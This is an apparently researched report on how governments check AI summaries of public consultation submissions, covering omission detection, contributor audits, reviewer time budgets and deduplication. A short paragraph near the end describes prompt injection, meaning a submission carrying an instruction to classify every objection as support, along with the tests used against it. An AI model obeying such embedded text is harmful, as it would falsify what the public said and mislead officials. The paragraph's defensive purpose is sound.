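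No published test seems to cover the strongest models now available. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the main model in Fox and colleagues' experiment. With the single prompt, it flagged 34% of notes with an omission and 6% of complete ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, more reasoning almost closed GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing when a simple rule defined the set, such as "words with a double letter". It didn't help GPT-5.1 write better software tests, where no such rule exists, and no simple rule defines the set of arguments in a consultation either.

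People aren't necessarily better than models at finding omissions, but they may have different weaknesses. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The doctors' task was different from the models', so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Checking one submission at a time

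For a consultation, the two-step method should start with individual submissions, because models can list the contents of a short text reliably. In Fox and colleagues' study, a model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written into made-up appointments. Distinct points get lost when the arguments from thousands of submissions are combined, so the model should check each submission's arguments against the theme list or summary before they are merged.

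Even a check that misses most omissions could be useful, because several people often make the same point. Suppose 20 of 20,000 contributors mention dialysis and the summary leaves it out. If the more expensive check performed as it did on medical notes, it would flag about five of those 20 submissions, along with about 540 that the summary covers properly. Officials would have a 95% chance of finding the dialysis point if they read 245 of the flagged submissions at random. Without the check, they would have to read 2,781 submissions from the whole consultation to have the same chance.

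This estimate assumes the check misses each submission independently, which could easily be wrong. In the medical notes, omissions were hardest to spot when the missing fact was still mentioned somewhere else, and the single prompt flagged only four of 57 such notes. Similarly, if a summary says "people worried about late buses", the check might miss all 20 dialysis submissions, because the model could treat that phrase as covering them.

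The settings that separated good notes from bad ones in the experiment also failed on notes from commercial products until Fox and colleagues recalibrated them. The lead author works for Composo, a company that runs this kind of check and so has a commercial interest in the results. A department should therefore test any such tool on its own submissions by removing known themes from the summary and counting how many the tool finds.

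### Whether the flags help people

A tool that finds omissions is useful only if reviewers act on what it flags. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine, where omissions seem to be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. Their system lists the most important sentences that an AI summary leaves out. For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags from this system and the top ten from a general-purpose language model, without knowing which was which. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the trained system's ten flags as real omissions, compared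 with 3.3 of the general-purpose model's.

So people can use a list of flags to confirm real omissions, though roughly half to two-thirds of the flags are false alarms or too minor to matter. Because every clinician saw the flags, the study can't show how many omissions they would have found without them, or whether the list made them less likely to look for anything else.

Training a model on past consultation summaries would be risky because they reflect what earlier officials chose to report, whereas clinicians' summaries are a reasonable guide to what matters in a patient's record. A model trained on the fracking summary would learn to leave out new climate research.

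A department could test whether flags help by randomly dividing its reviewers into two groups and removing a few themes from the draft summary. Both groups would read the same submissions and summary, but only one would get the model's flags. The department would then compare how many of the removed themes each group found. If the model failed to flag some of those themes, the same comparison for them alone would show whether the flags had made reviewers less thorough.

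## Taking the draft back to the people who were consulted

Every check so far leaves officials to work out what a draft has missed. The people who wrote the submissions have an easier task, because each has to remember only their own. A dialysis patient who wrote about losing a treatment slot can look for that point in the draft summary of the bus consultation and see that it isn't there. An official would have to remember all 20,000 submissions to do the same for everyone.

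In a stakeholder audit, contributors check a draft analysis for what it leaves out, officials revise it, and contributors check the new version. Some governments never go back to contributors. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which drew 510, 73 and 326 submissions, and found that none of the three governments had created a feedback loop. Their paper reproduces a widely used scale of public participation from IAP2, an association of practitioners. The scale defines consulting as obtaining "public feedback on analysis, alternatives and/or decisions". Showing people an analysis of their submissions fits that definition.

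Contributors can't check everything, though. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns that participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymised and aggregated. A dialysis patient can't tell whether the summary is fair to the other 19,999 people. In the audit, contributors should therefore be asked whether their own point is in the draft and still means what they meant, not whether the summary is accurate.

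### How the audit works

The department publishes the draft theme list and summary while officials can still change both. Each contributor gets a private link to a page with their submission, the themes the system assigned to it, and the summary passages on those themes. On the same page, the department asks what is missing. The link has to be private because submissions can contain details about people's health. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can get a reference number when they submit.

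The dialysis patient's page would show the theme "difficulty using the app" and a sentence about the app. The patient would report that the draft left out the treatment slot. An official would open the submission, confirm the point is there, and search the other submissions for it. The official would then add the point, restore a lost detail, or leave the draft alone and give a reason.

Each decision goes into a change log with the report that prompted it and the wording before and after. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for a similar purpose. It links people's input to specific changes, and entries can be added but not edited. A contributor could use such a log to find out what happened to their report without making a formal complaint.

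Before the first round, officials should decide when the audit will end, or they may be tempted to stop when the reports become inconvenient. A fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, but the last round may still turn up important omissions. Stopping when reports stop coming in is also risky, because officials can't tell from the silence whether contributors are satisfied or have lost interest.

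A better test is to ask contributors chosen at random to check the draft. If 100 do so and officials confirm no omissions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the draft omits a point from fewer than 3% of contributors. This assumes that people who agree to check are similar to those who don't, and that they notice what is missing. Each round needs new people, because asking the first group again only tests whether officials fixed the problems that group found. A reasonable rule is to stop when a new group finds no omissions, or after two rounds at most, and to publish any reported omissions still in dispute.

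### The Co-creation Provenance Lab

The Co-creation Provenance Lab, an open-source tool that Mahajan released with the audit of Canada's consultation, covers several of these steps. Given the submissions and a draft summary, it lists the submissions that the draft covers poorly and the concepts it leaves out, and links each claim in the draft to the closest submissions. Officials can compare revised drafts to see whether coverage of the worst-covered groups has improved. The tool can also generate pages where individuals check whether the summary represents their submission.

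Mahajan describes the result as "genuine human-in-the-loop oversight at scale", but this is a claim about the tool's design. The main text of the paper reports no trial with officials or contributors, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. We don't know how many contributors would open their page, whether they would understand it, or whether officials would change a summary in response to contributors' reports. A department could test part of this by giving volunteers a draft with some of their points removed and counting how many of the missing points they report.

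The pages for individuals would be misleading if they used coverage scores to show who is represented. In the worked example, the dialysis patient's coverage score was 0.73, well above the threshold, so the page would reassure the patient even though the draft leaves out their point.

Tuning a summary to the score can also add sentences that use the right words but misstate what contributors said. Suppose officials add "Booked minibuses will get patients to hospital on time". This contradicts what the patient wrote, but it concerns late arrivals and hospital care in about the same proportions as the sentence that would have fixed the omission, so in the three-number example it would also raise the patient's score to 0.93. A real embedding model might separate the two sentences somewhat better, but the patient would see the problem immediately, so the page should show contributors the wording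 and let them judge it.

### What researchers learned by taking findings back

Social researchers have long used a similar method called member checking, in which they return transcripts or findings to the people they interviewed. In a 2017 review, Thomas, who taught research methods at the University of Auckland, found little evidence that member checks improved research findings, but considered it good practice for evaluators to have stakeholders review draft reports.

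*Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes a careful example from a study that interviewed 63 people about how they came to seek help for melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The researchers asked nurses which interviewees were well enough to take part, then posted 50 of them a four-page summary of the themes, with quotations and blank spaces for comments. Within the two weeks allowed, 28 people (56%) returned it, with younger people less likely to reply. Almost all who replied agreed with the summary, and the team didn't need to reanalyse anything.

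The summary may simply have been good. But the cover letter said that it represented the experiences important to most of the people interviewed, so someone whose unusual experience was missing could reasonably conclude that the summary was correct. The same wording in a consultation would give the dialysis patient a reason not to report the omission.

For *Interviewee Transcript Review* (2009), Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe sent full transcripts to 51 people they had interviewed about cancer screening policy in Canada. Twenty-two replied (43%), and 16 of them made changes. They added 43 statements and removed 39, but only two people contributed substantial new insights. That is little improvement across a whole set of transcripts, but it might be worthwhile in a consultation, where one person's point can be important. Some interviewees said they hadn't read their transcript carefully because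 it was too long, so contributors should get a short page to review. Two people removed particularly important or controversial remarks. In a consultation, contributors should be able to add a clarification, but the original submission should stay in the record unless they ask to withdraw it.

People corrected the researchers more readily in a study around Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, returned with findings about the pressures that can push people into crimes such as illegal hunting. They held 18 sessions with 88 people, mostly villagers but also park staff, charity workers and a university researcher. The villagers looked at pictures of each pressure, said whether any were missing, and ranked them by importance. They changed the researchers' ranking and added new examples. The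 team thinks the earlier interviews missed some of this partly because officials were present.

Older men and community leaders tended to speak more than women and younger people, even though the team ran separate groups for men and women. Fifty-two of the 88 participants hadn't taken part in the earlier fieldwork, and their feedback was useful too. A carer who never mentioned dialysis in a submission might likewise notice that it is missing from the bus summary. Officials would then need to check whether any contributor had made the point. If nobody had, the point is new evidence rather than something the AI omitted.

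Smaller exercises suggest other ways to ask. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study with Indigenous people in British Columbia, six participants helped researchers revise themes that didn't match their experience and combine ones that overlapped. *Defining Optimal Post-prison Care for Those With Psychosis* describes a "stress test" in which 14 experts had to think of reasons why a proposed model of care would fail, and produced 47 cards of ideas. Officials could similarly ask contributors to assume that the summary had left out something important and say what it was. Contributors would find it easier to disagree this way than if they were asked whether the summary looks right.

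### Critique rounds in the Habermas Machine

The best experimental evidence that feedback improves an AI's draft comes from the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the drafts themselves, wrote critiques of the winning draft, and received revised versions.

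In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put work into it, so the team ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had seen the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher. The experiment's best-known result is that people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but this isn't evidence about feedback, because the human mediators received no critiques.

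The critiques also gave minority opinions more weight. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The team suggests that the first draft appealed to the majority, which prompted the minority to object.

This measure places each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with a proposal. It can show that a statement moved towards the minority's position, but not whether the statement kept a particular argument. A revised summary of the bus consultation could move towards the opponents of the change and still leave out the point about dialysis.

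Participants' own views moved in the other direction. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a consultation has to report what they originally submitted. Officials therefore shouldn't lower a theme's count when some contributors stop insisting on it after reading the draft.

The system's method of choosing a statement would also work poorly for a consultation summary. One unhappy person can change the result in a group of five, but the rankings of 20 dialysis patients would have almost no effect among 20,000 contributors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. But a summary can report both sides of a disagreement, so it doesn't need to win a vote. *Accountable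 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's related objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

The experiments used an early language model. A current one could read far more opinions at once, but people's time would still be limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. In a stakeholder audit, an AI representative would have only the information the contributor had given it. If that was just the submission, the representative would be another model comparing a submission with a summary, and could misread the submission in the same way as the first model.

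### Who comes back

The people who reply to a second round may be those who already had the most influence. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate consultations. Aaronson and Moreno similarly note that the few people who reply to first rounds tend to be policy insiders.

The number of people who reply matters less if officials judge each report on its content. One report from a dialysis patient is enough if the point is in the submissions and missing from the draft. Suppose 20 of 20,000 contributors made the point, and anyone who checks the draft notices the gap. The chance that at least one of them replies is then:

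| Share of these 20 people who would reply | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

These rates are much lower than the 43% and 56% in the interview studies, whose participants had already spent time with the researchers. The chance also depends on how likely these particular people are to reply. If 10% of contributors reply overall but only 2% of dialysis patients do, the audit will probably miss the point those patients raised, even if it receives many replies in total. The department should therefore publish reply rates for each group.

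### Lobbying and delay

A second round also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the summary. A bus company might send the department hundreds of demands to soften criticism of its app. Officials can limit this by letting people ask for their own missing points to be restored, but not for anyone else's to be removed. Theme counts should change only when officials correct how the original submissions were matched to themes, so that a thousand reports of the same omission have no more effect than one. The log should name any organisation whose report leads to a change.

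Some people will send new evidence instead of reporting an omission. Officials should log it separately and pass it to the people writing the advice, noting that it arrived after the draft. After the Lambeth case, officials can't safely discard important evidence just because the audit is limited to earlier material.

Repeated rounds can take a long time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public helped to redesign the American system for allocating kidneys. The result was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. An audit can be quicker because it only has to correct a summary, not design a policy. Both interview studies gave people just two weeks to reply. Canada had more than three months between publishing its summary and launching its AI strategy, which was enough time for two short rounds.

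### Open rounds and a paid panel

To reach people who wouldn't volunteer, the department can pay a small panel drawn by lot from groups that the draft seems to cover poorly. Coverage scores and the officials' own reading can help identify these groups. Payment helps people attend who couldn't otherwise afford to give up an afternoon, and drawing names by lot prevents an organisation from choosing who takes part. Some people will decline, so the department should draw replacements from the same group.

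A panel is less likely than a well-answered open round to find a very rare point. Suppose a panel has 60 members, 12 from each of five groups, and all 20 people who mentioned dialysis belong to the group of 800 disabled people and carers. The panel has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Choosing all 60 members from that group would raise the chance to 79% but leave the other four groups unrepresented.

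Running both the open round and the panel makes it more likely that at least one of the dialysis patients checks the draft. The chance is about 74% if 5% of them would reply to the open round, and 51% if only 2% would. The panel's members can also recognise problems they didn't write about themselves, as the new participants did in Vietnam. Each member should check their own submission first, then discuss in small groups what the summary might have missed. Organisations' representatives should meet separately, so that they don't do most of the talking.

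### A seven-week timetable

The table below sets out an audit for the 20,000 submissions on rural buses. It assumes that 5% of contributors (1,000 people) reply to the open round and that 400 of them report an omission. It also assumes that each report takes ten minutes to check and that a staff day is seven and a half hours. A department should replace these planning assumptions with its own figures after a first audit.

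| Week | Work | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the draft in plain language, then build and test the contributors' pages | 8 |
| 2–3 | Run the open round and answer questions | 3 |
| 2–3 | Recruit the panel of 60 and hold six sessions | 10 |
| 4 | Check 400 reports against the submissions | 9 |
| 4 | Search for confirmed omissions elsewhere, revise the themes and summary, and log the changes | 7 |
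| 5–6 | Ask people who reported omissions to check the changes, and ask 100 new people drawn by lot to check the draft | 4 |
| 7 | Check about 80 more reports, make the final changes and publish the log | 5 |
| | Total | 46 |

Paying each panel member £50 and each of the 100 new people £20 would add £5,000.

At the average pace of CAT's users, one person would need about 71 days to read all 20,000 answers to a single question. If a consultation had only one question, a department might reasonably take the extra 25 days to read everything, then run a smaller audit or none. With 17 questions, as in the benefits consultation, reading every answer would take about 1,200 days if everyone answered every question. An audit would also take longer with more questions, because the draft would be longer and contributors would have more to report. But each contributor would still check only their own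 submission.

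## Budgeting reviewers' attention as submissions multiply

Running the AI analysis again costs little, so staff time limits the checking. To plan that time, a department needs to know how long each check takes, how much reviewers miss as the hours pass, and which checks take longer when more people write in.

### What the published review times measure

Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check Consult's marks in the benefits consultation, according to the Incubator for AI, and 23 seconds in the Scottish pilot. Both figures are for one answer to one question, so checking a submission with answers to all 17 benefits questions would take more than five minutes at that pace.

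Multiplying the median by the number of answers gives too low a total, because some checks take much longer than the rest. In both evaluations, more than a fifth of checks took at least a minute. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, as task times often do, the averages would be 58 and 53 seconds. Some of the longest times probably include breaks, since the Incubator measured the time between a reviewer opening one answer and opening the next. The benefits reviewers made 104,738 checks in the two main rounds, which would take 553 hours at 19 seconds each and about 1,690 hours at 58 seconds. A department should budget for a total between the two.

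The fastest checks seem too quick to find omissions. In the benefits consultation, reviewers checked some answers in under five seconds. These answers averaged 14 words, and reviewers changed an average of 0.4 themes in each. Reading 14 words takes three or four seconds, which leaves about a second to look through the theme list and change a mark. The timestamps may be unreliable, but if they are right, a reviewer had time to recognise a familiar theme and hardly any to consider whether the answer made a point that no theme on the list covered.

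CAT's theme review is slower, at 160 minutes per 100 answers or 1.6 minutes each, because reviewers also decide whether to change the list of themes. Users estimated these times themselves, and the Department for Transport reports a range from 45 minutes to five hours per 100 answers. Reading 598 answers would take 16 hours on average, but between 4.5 and 30 hours depending on the reader and the answers.

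Other departments can learn from the water review how long experts took to check one sample of responses, but not how long it would take to check 50,000 submissions. The UK government announced that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 submissions and that experts "only needed 22 hours to check the results". That would be under two seconds per submission if they had checked them all. But the Independent Water Commission describes the comparison with human reviewers as covering "a sample of responses", without giving its size. At 19 to 23 seconds per check, 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 to 4,200 checks. If the 22 hours includes both groups of experts who took part, the number of different answers checked may be only half that.

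### Long sessions and rare points

In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth tested how well people keep watch for something that seldom happens. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

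People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if they aren't tired. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

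Some of these misses may be slips of the finger. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. But the effect also shows up among professionals, who have more time and more reason to be careful. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

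These were all visual tasks with a known target. A consultation reviewer reads text, usually at their own pace, and doesn't know what the missing argument will look like. In a closer experiment, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, though participants still knew roughly what an attack was. Not knowing the target probably makes the reviewer's job harder, but reviewers also mark common themes all the time, so they have more to keep them alert than Mackworth's volunteers did.

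The evidence on fatigue is also weaker outside the laboratory. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial there, covering about 1.2 million women, in which the second reader worked through some batches in reverse order. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, this should leave at least one of them fresh for every case. Reversing the order made no significant difference to the number of cancers they found.

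A department could plan on reviewers missing 30% of rare points, though that figure is a guess borrowed from other tasks. To keep a 95% chance of noticing a theme that appears in 0.5% of submissions, reviewers would then need to read 855 submissions instead of 598, which would take 23 hours instead of 16. Working in short sessions is an easy precaution. Sixteen hours is 32 half-hour sessions, which four people could finish in two days if each did two sessions every morning and two every afternoon.

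Practice on frequent examples may also help. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets, and feedback on each answer, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Reviewers could spend about 16 minutes at the start of the day on ten old submissions, half of them containing an unusual argument that an earlier team overlooked. Nobody seems to have tested this on consultations, but a department that already plants omissions to test its reviewers could find out whether the warm-up improves their results.

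### What a fixed amount of reading can find

The table below shows how many people must make a point before a random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It covers one question and assumes 1.6 minutes per answer and a reader who notices everything.

| Answers read | Hours | Among 1,000 | Among 25,000 | Among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.2 | 24 people | 615 people | 24,700 people |
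| 598 | 16 | 4 people | 124 people | 5,000 people |
| 2,995 | 80 | Read everything (27 hours) | 24 people | 1,000 people |

In a consultation with 25,000 submissions, 16 hours of human reading would probably include at least one from a group of 124 people. With a million submissions and the same reading time, the group would need 5,000 people to have the same chance. Both groups are about 0.5% of the total, so a department could truthfully report the same sampling standard for both consultations, even though 40 times as many people could go unread in the larger one.

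If a group stays at 20 people as the consultation grows, finding at least one of them takes 138 random answers (3.7 hours) out of 1,000, about 3,480 (93 hours) out of 25,000, and about 139,100 (3,700 hours) out of a million. Reading everything would take 683 hours for one driving test question with 25,600 answers and almost 26,700 hours for a million answers. Random reading therefore can't protect small groups in the largest consultations in any realistic amount of time. These groups depend on the model, on samples from the groups most affected, and on contributors checking the draft.

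### Which work grows

The number of main themes hardly depends on how many answers come in. In the live pilots of CAT, the ports consultation had about 34 answers per question and an average of 17 main themes in the final lists, while the driving test consultation had about 25,600 answers per question and 16 main themes. Reviewing the main themes therefore takes a similar amount of thought in both, although reviewers of the larger consultation will read a sample rather than every answer.

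The number of rare points, or golden insights, is less predictable. The same consultations had 10 and 64 per question. But the survey in Kharkiv had 24 from 377 answers, while the transport strategy consultation averaged 15 from about 2,300, so the number depends on the subject and the question as well as on volume. In a study of American public comments, Spangher and colleagues found that provisions with any comments had an average of 7.8 but a median of two, so many had only one or two people telling the agency what was wrong with them.

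The work of signing off themes grows with the number of questions. The Scottish consultation had only six questions, but the Incubator for AI still concluded that the process "would not scale well" because of the effort of repeating it on future consultations. A faster model wouldn't remove that effort.

The next table gives a budget in hours for one question. The reading samples follow the earlier plan for 20,000 submissions, except that officials read every submission when there are 1,000. The 64 rare points come from the driving test consultation, and the 160 long submissions are close to the 164 that the water review received by email or post. The other quantities are planning assumptions.

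| Work | What makes it grow | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading samples, at 1.6 minutes per answer | Little, once a consultation is large | 27 | 38 | 38 |
| Checking the mapping of 60 answers for each of 16 themes, at a minute each | Number of main themes | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Checking 10, 64 or 200 rare points, at 15 minutes each | Number of distinct views | 3 | 16 | 50 |
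| Reading 10, 160 or 500 long submissions, at 30 minutes each | Number of organisations affected | 5 | 80 | 250 |
| Reading 0, 500 or 20,000 personal additions to campaign letters, at a minute each | Volume | 0 | 8 | 333 |
| Total hours | | 51 | 158 | 687 |

On these assumptions, a thousand times as many submissions take about 13 times as much staff time. The largest budget is about 92 working days, which is manageable for a national consultation with a million submissions. Long submissions usually cover several questions, so the row for them should appear once in the whole budget, while most other rows repeat for every question.

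The totals don't show, however, that sampling becomes less sensitive as submissions multiply. The 38 hours of sampling would probably catch any point made by 250 people among 25,000, but among a million, about 10,000 people would have to make the same point. The extra money in the largest budget goes on long documents and personal additions, because reading more of these still turns up new points.

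### Campaigns that aren't copies

Campaign submissions can differ from one another, though officials often treat them as duplicates. In the water review, almost all submissions came through campaigns, but only the 970 from WildFish followed what the Commission calls "a single, uniform template". Reading that template once would have saved 969 readings, or 2% of the total.

Most of the rest came through two surveys based on the Commission's own questions, one from the campaign group Organise and the other from 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The Commission added the answers to its main analysis where the question wording matched its own, and analysed the others separately. For a question about contributors' backgrounds, the second survey added 24,340 answers to the 1,650 received through the official form and email.

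38 Degrees' *Independent Water Commission* (2025) describes how the campaign group turned the views of more than 28,000 people into a report for the consultation team, with the message that "the public is angry, and they want change". A campaign has good reason to present its supporters as united, and officials who read such a report instead of the survey answers would be relying on a summary they hadn't checked. The answers should therefore go through the same analysis as everyone else's.

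A campaign can also collect the most personal evidence in a consultation. The benefits consultation received answers through a campaign website that asked people how losing PIP, a disability benefit, would affect them or someone they cared for. Discarding these answers as campaign material would have removed many first-hand accounts of the policy's likely effects. They were also harder to classify, since reviewers agreed with each other much less than in the main consultation. A department should therefore allow more time per answer for this kind of campaign.

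### Removing copies but keeping what people added

When submissions are copies, removing them saves a lot of reading. In the US consultation on food shops, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine letters. Reading each letter once would save 466 readings, or about 12 hours at 1.6 minutes per comment.

Separating identical letters from other submissions keeps them from crowding rare points out of a random sample. Suppose 20 of 20,000 contributors mention dialysis, and a campaign then sends 180,000 identical letters. The chance that a sample of 300 includes the dialysis point falls from 26% to 3%. Removing the letters, or sampling them separately, brings it back to 26%.

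Spangher and colleagues grouped near-copies among American comments using MinHash, which quickly estimates how much wording two texts share, and extracted arguments only from representative comments in each group. That suits a study of 42.3 million comments, but a department that did the same could miss whatever people had added to a template.

A small example shows how. Software can compare texts by listing every run of five consecutive words in each, then dividing the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in both texts together. If no run repeats, a 300-word template has 296 of them. A contributor who adds 60 words at the end has 356, of which 296 match:

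similarity = 296 ÷ 356 = 0.83

If the software groups texts that score 0.8 or more and keeps one from each group, it could discard this letter as a copy. At that threshold, a contributor could add up to 74 words and have them all discarded with the letter. The average driving test answer was only 28 words, so 74 is ample to explain that the hospital gives away a dialysis patient's slot if the patient arrives late.

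The software should remove the template text from each letter and send any remaining sentences to the AI analysis and the reviewers as if they were a short submission, with a link to the full letter for context. It should also flag small edits, because changing "I support" to "I oppose" reverses a letter's meaning while leaving nearly all of its text matching the template.

### False names and AI-written submissions

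Spangher and colleagues count about 25 million comments in the 2017 US proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Companies working for the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million comments opposing the existing net neutrality rules, many in people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names.

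In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified about 1.3 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission that a program had probably assembled by choosing between interchangeable phrases. Each made the same argument in different wording, so removing exact copies would not have caught them. Despite the volume of comments, the commission took the unusual step of citing individual ones in its response. Spangher and colleagues used about 1,200 links between comments and responses from that docket to test their matching method.

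With a language model, producing such variation takes almost no effort. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 AI-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Spangher and colleagues found that newer models imitate the style of public comments far better than their substance, and warn that this could help AI-written comments get past filters.

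Recent cases involve both organised campaigns and individuals. Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed limits on gas heaters, and its board rejected the limits in June 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* later traced the comments to CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises its use of AI. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and write the objection, for £45. A planning officer who receives 200 objections from such a service can't treat them as copies, because each may cite different policies.

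Looser matching would group more of these texts but also lose more personal additions. If software groups submissions by meaning instead of wording, "the bus is often late" and the lost dialysis appointment may be in the same group. A department should therefore use loose grouping only to divide submissions for sampling, never to delete them. Reviewers can read a few from each group and stop when they find only rewordings, while the AI still processes every submission.

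Trying to detect and exclude AI-written text would be worse. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Detectors have changed since, but even a perfect one would exclude a dialysis patient who had asked a chatbot for help with spelling. Because the legal test is whether a point is material, officials need to check a submission's facts more than its authorship. False identities matter more when officials report how many people support something, or when evidence depends on the writer's own experience.

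A submission could also contain a prompt injection, which is text intended to manipulate the model, such as an instruction to classify every objection as support. The Department for Transport lists tests against prompt injection among its continuing safety work on CAT. Software can easily search for obvious instructions. A reviewer who reads the original submission before seeing the AI's output would probably notice one too, but only if that submission is in the sample.

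### Would people alone have read more?

The Department for Transport says that analysts working without AI sometimes read only a sample of the answers to a very large consultation, whereas CAT processes every answer. Answers that no analyst would have opened therefore get at least a machine reading, and the model may catch a theme that a small human sample would miss.

But the number of answers people read matters. If analysts without AI carefully read 2,000 of the 25,600 answers to a driving test question, they would have a 95% chance of seeing any point made by about 37 people. If they used CAT and reviewed 120 answers, they would have the same chance only for a point made by about 630 people. Finding rarer points would depend on CAT, which missed a quarter of the human themes in blind tests. The AI process is clearly better only if people read about as much as they would without it.

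The other reply is that officials can use the time they save for harder reading. The Department estimates that CAT has saved 15,000 hours on 200,000 answers, or 4.5 minutes per answer. At that rate, it saved about 11,500 hours on the driving test consultation's six questions. Repeating the 25,000-submission budget above for all six questions, but counting the long submissions only once, would take 550 hours, or about 5% of the time saved. The Department could therefore do much more checking than CAT requires.

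A department can't argue both that nobody would have read all the submissions and that AI has freed the time it would have taken to read them. The Department calculates its saving against a scenario in which people rigorously analyse every answer. If they would have analysed only a sample of 2,000 answers per question, the work would have taken 900 hours, not 11,500, and a budget of 550 hours would use up most of the saving.

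Some of the time saved may never be spent on reading submissions. Scottish officials said that Consult let them concentrate on what the results meant for policy. But the UK government presents the tool as a way to save 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million in staff costs, and DSIT said in 2025 that major consultations would soon use it without officials reviewing every submission. If a department has already taken those days out of its staff budget, nobody will be available to do the harder reading. A department should therefore set aside hours for checking before it calculates the saving.

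## Publishing the evidence and answering objections

A department that has set aside hours for checking still has to convince outsiders that the checking was real. The phrase "officials reviewed the results" could describe either nominal review or meaningful oversight, and outsiders can only tell which it was if they can see what the reviewers did.

### What an outsider needs

Suppose a patients' group suspects that the council in the bus consultation missed the dialysis problem. If the council has published the submissions, the group can search them for "dialysis" and find the 40 people who raised it. To learn how the point was left out, the group also needs the AI's original theme list. If dialysis is on that list but not on the final one, a person removed it.

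| What the department publishes | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| The submissions, with the themes assigned to each | Whether a view is missing from the theme list, the mapping or the summary |
| The theme list before and after review | Whether the AI missed a theme or people removed it |
| Prompts, model versions and dates | What the model had to do, and whether another run gives similar themes |
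| How many submissions people read, and how they chose them | How rare a theme could be and still probably turn up |
| The log of human changes, with reasons | Whether reviewers added anything, and who decided what |
| Error estimates, with the definition of an error | What the accuracy figure means, and whether reviewers saw the AI's answer first |

The department should save the model's original output and publish it with the prompts, because no one can recreate the analysis from the prompts alone. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies withdraw old models.

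### What the UK and Canada disclosed

The UK has been the most open about its tools. DSIT's transparency record for Consult names the model (GPT-4o), sets out each step of the analysis and reports test results, including one in which a human labeller did better than the AI. The Incubator for AI has also released the code as an open-source package called ThemeFinder. But the record covers the tool rather than any particular consultation, and it dates from May 2025, when Consult was in early development. Contributors therefore can't use it to find out which model or theme list officials used a year later. It also doesn't link to the submissions used in the tests.

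The Department for Transport published CAT's error rates in December 2025, including the blind results, which are worse than the live ones. The department's transparency record for CAT was still a draft at the time.

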